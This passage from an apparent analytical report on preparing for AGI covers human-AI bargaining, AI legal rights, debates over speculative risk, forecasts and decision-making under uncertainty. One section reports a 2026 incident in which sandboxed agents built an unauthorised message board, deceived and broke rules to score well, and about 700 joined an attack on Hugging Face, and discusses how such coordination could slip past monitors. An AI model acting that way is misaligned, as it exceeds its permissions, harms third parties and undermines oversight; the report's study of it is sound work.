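When two parties doubt each other, the range of prices they would both accept shrinks from both ends. Suppose an AI's cooperation is worth 20 to a company, and the AI wants at least 4 for it. If they trust each other, they can agree on any price between 4 and 20. If each thinks there is only a 50% chance that the other will keep its word, the AI will ask for at least 8 and the company will pay at most 10, so they can still agree. At 40%, the AI will ask for at least 10 and the company will pay at most 8, so they can't agree. A modest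 increase in trust on either side could therefore make a deal possible.

### Legal rights as a basis for peace

The law could make promises to AI systems easier to believe. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that AGIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies can. Their argument is based on human safety and applies whether or not AI systems are conscious. They begin with what they expect under present law, which treats an AI as its owner's property. In the payoff table, the first number in each cell is the AI's payoff. An "attack" by people can simply mean switching the AI off or retraining it.

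| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack. Threatening the AI with legal penalties does not help, because it already expects people to destroy it if they can.

Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be deleted would be too fragile to keep the peace. Under such a right, people would still make the AI work for them, but would treat it less badly. To avoid conflict, the AI must get more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and people must get more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. This is possible if attacking an unresisting opponent brings 5,000 to divide between them, but not if it brings only 3,999. People also lose more as the right gives the AI more, so the AI has reason to expect them to withdraw it.

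Trade makes both humans and AIs better off. An AI might invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court could make either side pay if it broke the contract. In Salib and Goldstein's example, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades both have more than the 5,000 they could have gained by attacking. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because the winner could destroy the court. Trade contracts work because each is small enough to enforce, and because an attack would end all future trade.

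Salib and Goldstein do not account for the two sides valuing later trades less, and say that doing so would generally just mean that more trades were needed. But more trades are not always enough. Suppose there are 100 trades a year, together worth 300 to each side, and a 5% chance each year that trade will end. Future trade is then worth 6,000 on average, which is more than an attack would bring. If the chance is 10%, trade is worth only 3,000 however long the two sides are willing to wait, and attacking is better. Real trade with an AGI might be worth far more, but the example shows that peace depends on both sides expecting trade to last.

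They might not expect this if AI is improving quickly. Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI could be better than people at everything and still gain from trading with them, for example by paying them to maintain its computers while it did more valuable work. They accept that this would not hold for an AI powerful enough to defeat humanity at almost no cost, so they would not give AI systems a right to improve themselves, copy themselves or keep secrets.

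Both sides also have to trust each other. If trade is worth 6,000, each should choose it only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same, since whoever trades with an attacker gets nothing. Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade encourages peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict, and in an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But neither group in these cases expected the other to become vastly more capable within a few years.

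*Against Coercion* (2026) would go further and give an AI permanent ownership of its weights and of the computers it needs to exist. It argues that AI systems would then support the legal order because the law protected them from each other as well as from people. But such a right could prevent anyone from switching off an AI that had become a threat. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that courts routinely balance conflicting human rights, so a law could give an AI rights and still allow people to shut it down after a fair procedure. In an emergency, the procedure would have to come after the shutdown. Keeping the weights would then be important, because an AI that won its case could be switched back on.

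## Objections to planning around speculative systems

Salib and Goldstein want lawmakers to give AGIs property rights. A critic might ask why anyone should work on that while employers already use AI to decide whom to hire. Nordmann made this complaint before the current AI boom, in *If and Then* (2007), about ethicists who debated immortality, thought-reading machines and greatly enhanced minds as if these were about to arrive.

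### How an "if" turns into a "must"

Nordmann objects to what he calls the "if and then" syndrome. Someone says that if a certain technology became possible, it would have alarming consequences. People start to discuss the consequences and soon drop the "if". For example, it is reasonable to ask whether, if we could make people immortal, withholding the treatment would be a kind of murder. But once the "if" is dropped, anyone who doubts today's research on immortality is treated as already complicit in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed.

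Nordmann argues that this does harm because ethical concern is scarce and present technologies need it. His example is deep-brain stimulation, which uses electrodes in the brain to relieve tremors and severe depression at the flick of a switch. Doctors were already using it in 2007, and it raised hard questions about controlling a person's mood from outside. Nordmann feared that ethicists would neglect it because it was much less exciting than a machine that reads thoughts.

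He also distrusted extrapolation. Paralysed patients could spell out words through a computer at 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits a minute in 2006. A workshop concluded that they might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020. They did not reach that speed by then, although by 2023 researchers at Stanford had achieved 62 words a minute, a bit less than half conversational speed.

Nordmann's scepticism has held up less well on AI. Nick Bostrom had written that nobody could rule out human-level AI by 2050, so the possibility was important to consider. Nordmann thought this reversed the burden of proof, and compared it to creationists demanding absolute proof of evolution. He called human-level AI "something that remains incredible". Nineteen years later, the president of OpenAI said he believed his company had built AGI. People who had ignored the possibility until it seemed credible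 would have had little time to prepare. This is only one case, and immortality still looks as remote as it did in 2007. But Nordmann also held that a scenario deserves scrutiny if people are already funding research because of it, and AGI now easily meets that test.

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that speculation was not the real problem. If ethicists discussed only what was present or likely, she argued, scientists would have no guidance on where their work was heading, and ethicists could not take on some of their most important projects. She thought people should work on whatever would do the most good, and that even an unlikely outcome could deserve preparation if it was bad enough.

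Roache is right that a rule against speculation would not be sensible, but Nordmann is right that the "if" tends to disappear. One example is an argument that the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, attributes to Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Schmidt dismissed worries about AI's climate damage on the grounds that people are not set up to coordinate on climate change and AGI has the best chance of solving it. Suppose that new data centres would certainly do 10 units of climate damage, and that an AGI would prevent 40 units if it arrived in time and people followed its advice. If the chance of both conditions being met is 20%, the expected benefit is 8 units, which is less than the damage. If the chance is 30%, the expected benefit is 12 units, which is more. Schmidt's argument could therefore be correct, but it needs to include an estimate of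 that chance.

Grunwald, in *Explorative Nanophilosophy*, takes a position between the two. He accepts speculation about future technology, provided that people make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on, but denies that such speculation is applied ethics. This distinction is useful for AI because a philosopher can explore what a just society of humans and AGIs would look like without knowing whether AGI is possible, while a legislator who wants to fine a company next year needs evidence about the company's machines.

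### Tiny chances of vast stakes

In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* answers it with a principle from risk management: the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Engineers apply this principle to nuclear reactors. Without some limit, though, it leads to absurd results.

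The best-known example is Pascal's mugging, which Yudkowsky named in 2007 and Bostrom later turned into a dialogue. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet, which contains $100, and promises to use magic tomorrow to save a quadrillion lives in another world. You give this a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true. But a trillionth of a quadrillion is a thousand, so handing over the wallet saves a thousand lives on average. If you decide that the chance is a thousand times smaller, the stranger can promise to save a thousand times as many people. You could resist if you found each promise less believable in proportion to its size, but it is hard to say why belief should always fall that fast.

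Philosophers call a theory of value fanatical if a large enough prize can always make up for a small chance of winning it. Hayden Wilkinson developed a serious argument for this counterintuitive view in *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022). Suppose you can save one life for certain. You would probably swap this for a 99% chance of saving a million lives. You would probably also accept another swap that multiplied the chance by 0.99 again and the number of lives by another million. After about 2,060 such swaps, the chance of saving anyone is one in a billion. If every swap was an improvement, and improvements add up, the final gamble must be better than saving one life for certain. To avoid that conclusion, you have to find a swap that made things worse, although they all look alike, or deny that a series of improvements makes things better.

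Ignoring any chance below some limit, such as one in a million, would avoid this problem, but it could also stop people from acting when their combined efforts would probably work. Suppose ten million people could each take an action with an independent one-in-ten-million chance of preventing a disaster. If they all acted, they would have a 63% chance of preventing it, but under this rule none of them would try. Ordinary prudence also involves small chances. It is not fanatical to wear a seat belt on a ten-mile drive in the United States, even though the drive has only about a one-in-eight-million chance of killing somebody. Wearing one takes almost no effort, we know the rate of fatal crashes from billions of journeys, and we don't have to imagine a larger benefit to justify it.

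Critics sometimes describe all planning for AGI as a Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands money and claims to have magic powers that make the stakes enormous. They would be right if AGI were about as likely as the stranger's magic, but many people now consider AGI likely, and *AI 2027* presents it that way too. Someone who gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2036 has an ordinary reason to prepare, as a town does when it has a 30% chance of a flood.

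The chance that one person's action changes the outcome may be tiny. Suppose that an extra $1 billion of safety research would reduce the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, and that each dollar contributes equally. A government that spends the whole sum has a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing extinction, and governments routinely guard against risks of that size. A person who gives $1,000 has a one-in-a-billion chance. With a world population of 8 billion, that gift saves eight lives on average, while the same money given to a good malaria charity, at about $5,000 per life, saves 0.2. The safety research looks forty times better, but the donor's gift will almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives.

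The objection still has force because the tenth of a percentage point is a guess. If it is more than forty times too high, the malaria charity is the better choice, and nobody can estimate the effect of safety research that precisely. An advocate might point out that extinction would also prevent a quadrillion future lives. On the original guess, the $1,000 now saves a million lives on average. Even if the guess is a million times too high, it saves one, which still beats the malaria charity. No realistic error in the estimate can now change the answer, so the donor has no reason to find out whether the research works and is in the same position as the person facing the mugger. The quadrillion figure also depends on the risk of extinction becoming very low after AGI and staying low.

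The donor's gift might also do harm, perhaps by paying for research that a careless company uses to build a stronger model. If the gift has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction and a 0.9-in-a-billion chance of causing it, nine-tenths of the expected benefit disappears. If it is even slightly more likely to cause extinction than to prevent it, the enormous stakes become a reason to keep the money. So Pascal's mugging is a weak objection to governments and large companies preparing for AGI, but a strong objection to telling individuals that they must give everything because the future is so big.

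### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Nordmann's claim that ethical concern is scarce has become the most common objection to discussing existential risk from AI. Proponents argue that attention, money and legislators' time are limited, and that warnings of extinction draw much of all three away from people whom AI is already harming. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) adds that legislators cannot design rules for a superintelligence that does not exist, so the effort is wasted as well as diverted. The paper counts job losses among the observable risks and cites more than 300 million jobs at risk. But that figure is also a forecast, so the line between present and speculative harms is less clear than the paper implies.

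Others worry about who decides which risks get priority. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that the fear of extinction mostly reflects the concerns of wealthy people in the global North. Kenya, for instance, had serious trouble with online misinformation before chatbots existed. If rich countries decide that extinction is the main danger, harms like this may drop off the international agenda without anyone consulting Kenyans.

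*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested one part of the argument in three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the average ratings.

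| Rating | First measurement | Repeated in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

The headlines reliably made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, the other three rows should show decreases. The only decrease was in May, when people who had read about existential risk thought immediate harms would matter slightly less. That result just missed the usual standard of significance after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for testing multiple hypotheses, and it did not reappear in June with a larger sample. In June, every group rated AI as more capable of causing immediate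 harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop caring about bias or misinformation, at least in the few minutes afterward. But people rating dangers do not have to choose between them. They can give every danger nine out of ten, whereas a ministry that assigns ten inspectors to frontier models cannot also have them investigate hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. To find out, researchers would need to know how a legislature would have spent its time if nobody had mentioned extinction.

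The available evidence on laws and funding mostly counts against the objection that worry about future AI distracts from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) assesses the argument premise by premise and finds it largely unsupported. It notes that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew as worry about extinction spread, and that organisations working on present harms kept receiving funding. In August 2023, three months after AI scientists and chief executives publicly compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war, the Ford Foundation granted $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. The foundation's 2021 grant to the group was $570,000 over five years. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered fraud, bias, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic dangers.

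California is even clearer evidence against the critics, because its legislature passed bills on both present and future harms. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills against deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risks. The British summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 is better evidence for the critics, because three of its four discussions of risk concerned catastrophic dangers. Its organisers replied that other international bodies were already dealing with present harms.

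None of this shows what would have happened otherwise. If funding for work on present harms rose from 10 to 15 units during the boom, it might have risen to 20 without the competition. But the competition does not seem very strong. *The current bottleneck is political will* counts 40 members of the US Congress who have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, which is many more than in early 2023 but only about 7% of all members.

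Talk of extinction also seems to be a poor way to get the public to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomised trial from March 2026 in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and reported how willing they were to act. Extinction was the least effective topic, scoring 14 out of 100. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and likewise recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health. Both sources come from people who want to mobilise the public about AI, so they have no obvious motive to play down an effective message. If they are right, people who fear superintelligence have a practical reason to campaign alongside people who fear unemployment, because concern about jobs mobilises more of the public.

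### Who gains from talk of AGI

Some critics worry more about who benefits than about where attention goes. The AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". Its case begins with the vagueness of the term, which also protects deep hype from disappointment. Promoters can claim that AGI will solve almost anything, whereas promoters of earlier technologies at least had to explain how those technologies would help. A politician who accepts the claim has a reason to give AI companies electricity, public money and freedom from rules. That makes the companies more powerful even if AGI never arrives, and more powerful still if it does.

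AI Now is especially worried about whose knowledge counts. Nurses have fought for a say in how hospitals use AI, and parents have fought facial recognition in schools. They can argue about a particular product because they know the ward or the classroom. When the subject is a future machine that will transform all work, its builders are treated as the experts on every kind of work, including nursing, and nurses are treated only as people it will affect. Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, notes that unions have had little say in AGI research, although it aims to transform labour. Students who think AGI is impossible or undesirable are also unlikely to make a career of building it. Agreement among people who work on AGI therefore partly reflects who chose to work on it, and outsiders should give it less weight than agreement among doctors about a drug.

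Salvaggio also describes "generality debt", which builds up when people put off hard decisions because a general machine is supposed to make them later. Hanna and Bender give an example from welfare policy. Sam Altman has suggested that after AGI everyone might receive "universal basic compute", a variation on basic income in which each person gets a share in the use of the system. Someone who needs to pay rent would then depend on the share's selling price and on the company that runs the computers. How to divide the wealth from AI is a political question that voters could start to answer now, with taxes that already exist.

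Part of the criticism looks weaker now than when it was made. AI Now argued in 2025 that existing models were shallow and could only remix what people had already made, which is hard to reconcile with the mathematics AI systems produced in 2026. Both AI Now and Salvaggio cited a survey in which 76% of 475 researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. But an argument about power can hold even if AGI is achievable, because a company that could replace most workers would have more influence over governments than one that only claimed it could.

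It is much harder to maintain that people invented the fear of AGI to sell it, because several people who voice that fear have little to gain from higher share prices. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Yoshua Bengio, a university professor who helped found modern AI, was lead author on a 2024 article in *Science* about managing its extreme risks. Others have attacked the companies directly, like the coalition that declared Anthropic unsafe in November 2026.

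AI Now answers that motives do not matter. It argues in its report that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry, because their warnings make AI look powerful and encourage an arms race with China. This is possible, and fear of a rival has helped to raise money before. In the 1980s, the American government spent $1 billion on a Strategic Computing Initiative, partly because it feared that Japan would dominate AI, and the programme failed to meet its goals. But AI Now offers little evidence of how large the warnings' effect has been. One of its examples, export controls on chips, also deprived Nvidia of a large part of its Chinese market, so the fear of AGI does not reliably serve the whole industry.

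Company leaders have asked for regulation. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models. This would have been a risky way to impress investors, because legislators might have taken the advice. Critics replied that licensing would favour OpenAI over start-ups, because OpenAI could afford the lawyers. When California considered a specific law the following year, SB 1047, OpenAI opposed it, arguing that such rules should be federal. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a milder Californian law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. Anthropic was already publishing one, so the law required little change from it. A company's general call for regulation is therefore weak evidence that it wants to be regulated. Support for a specific law that would cost it money and let outsiders check its work would be much stronger evidence.

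Promises of AGI have also been less persuasive than critics feared. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which Hanna and Bender had criticised. The moratorium would have blocked state laws on deepfakes and catastrophic risks, so people on both sides of the debate over whether AGI distracts from present harms had reason to oppose it.

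The objection is best applied to particular policies. If somebody cites AGI as a reason to exempt companies from copyright law or to build them power stations at public expense, we should ask whether the policy would still make sense if AGI came late or never. Cheap electricity for data centres might not make sense in that case. Requiring companies to let independent inspectors examine their models probably would, and it also reduces the companies' control over what the public knows.

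### Planning for the wrong kind of system

People who expect AGI and avoid all the errors described so far could still prepare for the wrong kind of system. Much AI safety research assumes a single agent with one set of goals. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) argues that AGI may instead appear first as a "patchwork", a group of agents with different skills, none of which is an AGI by itself. A company can design an aircraft even if no employee knows how to do it alone, and a group of agents might have general intelligence in the same way. The idea goes back at least to 2019, when Eric Drexler argued that superintelligent abilities were more likely to come from many limited AI services working together than from one all-purpose agent. A patchwork might also be cheaper, since narrow specialists can do many jobs for less.

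How planners picture future AI affects which safeguards work. If-then commitments usually depend on what one model can do, so a group of weaker models that has a dangerous ability only in combination might never trigger them. Testing agents one at a time has the same gap. *Institutional AI* (2026) warns that a system made up entirely of compliant agents can still behave dangerously because of how they influence each other. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance, each time it runs, of finding a forbidden way to contact other agents. A hundred tests of one agent have a 90% chance of revealing nothing wrong. If the company then runs 1,200 agents, there is a 70% chance that at least one will find the way and be able to tell the rest.

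Uncertainty about the kind of system also makes preparation less valuable. In the earlier example, preparation costs 5 units and halves a loss of 100, so it is worthwhile if the system is more than 10% likely to arrive. If it works that well only against a single agent, and prevents just a tenth of the loss when the danger comes from a group, a planner who thinks the two equally likely expects it to prevent 30 units, and the threshold rises to about 17%. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* suggests that describing AI in human terms makes speculative minds vivid, though it adds that nobody has measured how much this shapes the debate. If it does, planners may be surer of the single agent than they should be, since one mind is easier to imagine than a large group.

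The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 allows a brief test of these pictures. OpenAI was running many agents in separate sandboxes, each with its own hacking exercise. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that one agent set up an unauthorised message board on 8 July, and more than 50 others posted on it within a few hours. About 1,200 agents used the board during the week that Greenblatt and two colleagues studied, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

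A planner who had expected one unified agent would have been wrong about the structure, because hundreds of agents on the board never joined the attack and at least one refused. A reader in the Less Wrong discussion *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* quotes its reasoning: "This is malicious activity, I should avoid it." Drexler's picture of varied, specialised services does not fit well either. A single unreleased OpenAI model was behind about 95% of the activity, so most of the agents were copies of each other. That may have helped them cooperate, and it means that any flaw in one was probably present in nearly all of them.

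The older predictions were still useful. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the incident "exactly what has been predicted", on more levels at once than he had thought possible. For decades, people who worried about a single superintelligence had warned that a capable system might deceive people and break rules to achieve a trivial goal, and these agents did so to score well on an exercise. A reader in the Less Wrong discussion had expected ruthless behaviour of this general kind, but not that agents would recruit others, whose budgets were nearly used up, to sacrifice themselves for the group.

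Someone who had planned only for a single scheming agent would have known what behaviour to fear but might still have monitored the wrong place. Another reader expects that in future no single agent's record will clearly show coordination between agents, and that an employee handling alerts from hundreds of them may miss it. To catch it, a company would also have to monitor communication between its agents, including through shared storage that nobody meant them to use for messages.

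## Choosing what to do when arrival dates are uncertain

After deciding what kind of system to expect, people still have to decide when to expect it, and in late 2026 the estimates of well-informed people differ by more than a decade.

### Forecasts in late 2026

In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. The term means a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects it soonest, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

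Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. METR thought Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In the most aggressive version of their model three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4%. But METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere between 1.3 and 3. Several of the group's other calculations extrapolate from staff's self-reported productivity gains, or from a graph Anthropic published about its own research. Most of the calculations give dates between early 2027 and mid-2028, but the calculations overlap too much to count as separate confirmations.

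Other forecasts from October and November concern different systems. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, and 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) report what DeepMind's founder told an interviewer. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* reports the forecast by Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, and Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports one by the forecasting group Sentinel. Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, gave his forecast to Patel (2026) in an interview, *Paul Christiano*. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed his with Kokotajlo and Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

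| Forecaster | System | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027, without a substantial slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year, without any slowing down |
| Legg | "Minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks people typically can | 65% before 2028, provisionally |
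| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028, previously 2031 |
| Hassabis | AGI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Some of these differences come from definitions. Hassabis has proposed testing whether a system that knew only what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, which most people could not do. He and Legg could therefore expect the same progress in AI and still give different dates for AGI. Erdil and Kokotajlo, however, disagree about whether AI can keep making AI research more efficient without more computers, so that years of progress fit into months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give this more than a 10–20% chance of happening in the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts the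 chance above 50%.

Forecasts also change quickly. The Independent reported that, after *AI 2027*, a new model from the same group moved the forecast for superintelligence to 2034. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) later reported that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. Mortgages and degrees are much harder to change than forecasts, so a plan that makes sense only if AI arrives on this month's median date is fragile.

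### How earlier forecasts turned out

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The public and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months usually took between six and 18 months.

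| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Models complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
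| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054 | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers | September 2026 |

*AI 2027*, which many readers thought far-fetched, was among the most accurate forecasts. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the estimate to 75%. The scenario underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn, putting it at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

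These results don't show that the boldest forecaster is always right. Most of them reflect a single fact, that AI improved faster than people expected, so they are closer to one success for the optimists than to five. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested in Fortune (2025) that people who work at AI companies are also a self-selected group of optimists. Such a group will look wise whenever progress is fast, even if its members have no special knowledge.

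Some forecasts were fairly accurate. In a survey by Epoch AI, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of computer use, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The forecast was furthest off for Cybench, a test of hacking, where models beat it by 20 percentage points. Todd, like most forecasters, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

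### Why skill with benchmarks may not carry over to dates

Forecasters who predict test scores find out within a year or so whether they were right, and can correct their methods. Todd's forecasts improved after he noticed that going from 2% to 4% on a test is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Nobody can practise on the arrival of AGI in this way. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that in 2022 superforecasters, who had earned their reputation on questions that resolved much sooner, gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed, and a 20.5% chance that he would by 2050.

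The arrival date also depends on how high a score AGI would need, which cannot be worked out from the trend in scores. Suppose models can do three-hour tasks in April 2026, and that length doubles every four months. If AGI requires doing a week's work of 40 hours, it arrives in about July 2027. If it requires a year's work of 2,000 hours, it arrives around the middle of 2029. Two forecasters could therefore predict every test result perfectly and still differ by about two years. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (August 2026) said they did not know what length of task would correspond to fully automated coding, or whether any finite length would. They started using other measures partly for this reason.

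Forecasters may err in different directions on different questions. Open Philanthropy's analysis of an earlier forecasting tournament found that people had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, the number of publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. So when forecasters have underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, we can't correct their forecasts of AGI's economic effects simply by moving them earlier.

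None of this makes it safe to assume that general AI will arrive late. Between 2021 and 2023, its estimated arrival date on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from 2049 to 2037 and then to 2033. If Anyone Builds It's *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* rightly says that not knowing when AI will come is different from knowing it is far away.

### A choice between two futures

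Suppose a foundation can go all in, spending everything over the next two years on preparing for AGI, ignore AGI and carry on with its ordinary work, or hedge by doing some of each. The table shows how much good each option does if AGI comes soon and if it comes late. Regret is how much less good the foundation does than it would have done with the best option for that future.

| Option | AGI comes soon | AGI comes late | Largest regret |
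|---|---|---|---|
| All in | 100 | 20 | 70 |
| Hedge | 70 | 70 | 30 |
| Ignore | 0 | 90 | 100 |

If *p* is the chance that AGI comes soon, going all in is worth 20 + 80*p* on average, hedging is worth 70, and ignoring AGI is worth 90 − 90*p*. Going all in is best if *p* is above 62.5%, and ignoring AGI is best if *p* is below about 22%. Hedging is best in between, so people whose estimates of *p* differ within that range can still make the same choice.

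Just outside that range, the choice may not matter much. With Erdil's 20%, ignoring AGI is worth 72, only 2 more than hedging. With Legg's 65%, going all in is also worth 72. Erdil and Legg are forecasting different systems, but someone who trusted either number would gain very little by not hedging, and would lose a lot if that number were wrong.

Hedging also has the smallest maximum regret, which appeals to people who distrust all the probabilities. But following that rule would mean hedging even if AGI had only a 1% chance of coming soon, when ignoring AGI would be worth about 89 on average and hedging only 70. Hedging is also worthwhile only if it works well enough. If it were worth 50 in both futures instead of 70, it would still have the smallest maximum regret, but at every value of *p* one of the other options would be better on average.

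The best strategy for one foundation is not necessarily the best for a group of them. Suppose hedging yields only 45, because no foundation does two jobs well. If half the foundations committed fully to AGI and half ignored it, they would average 50 if it came soon and 55 if it came late. Either way, the group would do better than if every foundation hedged.

### What it is worth to wait

The foundation in the example chooses once, without learning anything more, but real planners can often wait for more evidence. If *p* is 50%, a foundation that knew which future was coming would get either 100 or 90. Its average would be 95, which is 25 more than it gets by hedging. With a clue that was right 80% of the time, the foundation would go all in or ignore AGI depending on the clue, and would average 78, only 8 more than hedging.

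Waiting has a drawback if preparation takes years, as in the example of training inspectors and rebuilding networks. Suppose the foundation can do nothing for a year and then learn the truth. If AGI is late, the foundation still gets 90. If AGI is coming soon, a late start yields less than 100. At even odds, waiting beats hedging only if the late start still yields more than 50. A foundation that hedges during that year and then switches could do better than one that only waits or only hedges, since its staff would already know the subject.

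The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that waiting matters most when a step cannot be undone. In their example, a planner who expects to learn more about the value of wild land should be more reluctant to build on it, even if the planner does not mind taking risks, because building destroys the chance to use what is learned. Releasing a model's weights is similarly hard to undo, since nobody can recall the copies. So is letting go a team of specialists that would take years to reassemble, and there caution means spending money now to keep them. "Wait and see" is therefore poor advice unless someone also works out which options will disappear in the meantime.

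### Testing a plan against many futures

Real decisions involve many more than two possible futures. AGI might come soon but spread slowly, or come late and improve very fast. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND, describes a method for such cases called robust decision-making. Analysts start with a proposed plan, use a computer to test it under thousands of combinations of assumptions, and find the conditions in which it fails. Then they change the plan and test it again. They are looking for a robust plan, one that does acceptably well across many futures even if it is best in none.

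For a government programme to retrain office workers, the method might show that the arrival date matters less than the time between AGI's arrival and its use by employers. Without agreeing on a date, the government could then make the courses shorter, or pay for them only when people start to lose jobs. The method's weakness is that its results depend on which futures analysts include and what they count as acceptable. If they leave out a future in which AI escapes human control, the results will not account for it.

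RAND has since recommended something similar for the whole United States. In a paper summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, it argues that nobody knows which strategy is best on the path to superintelligence, so the government should spend money now to keep its options open. This approach, which RAND calls "Freedom of Action", includes tools for seeing what AI systems can do at home and abroad, technology for verifying possible agreements, and emergency plans. Verification is one option worth funding, because a government that wants a treaty in 2029 can't have one if nobody has worked out how to check it. But RAND also wants the United States to secure a geopolitical advantage, and a visible attempt to do that could make rivals less willing to sign, so the country may not be able to keep both options open.

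### Resilience under "AI as Normal Technology"

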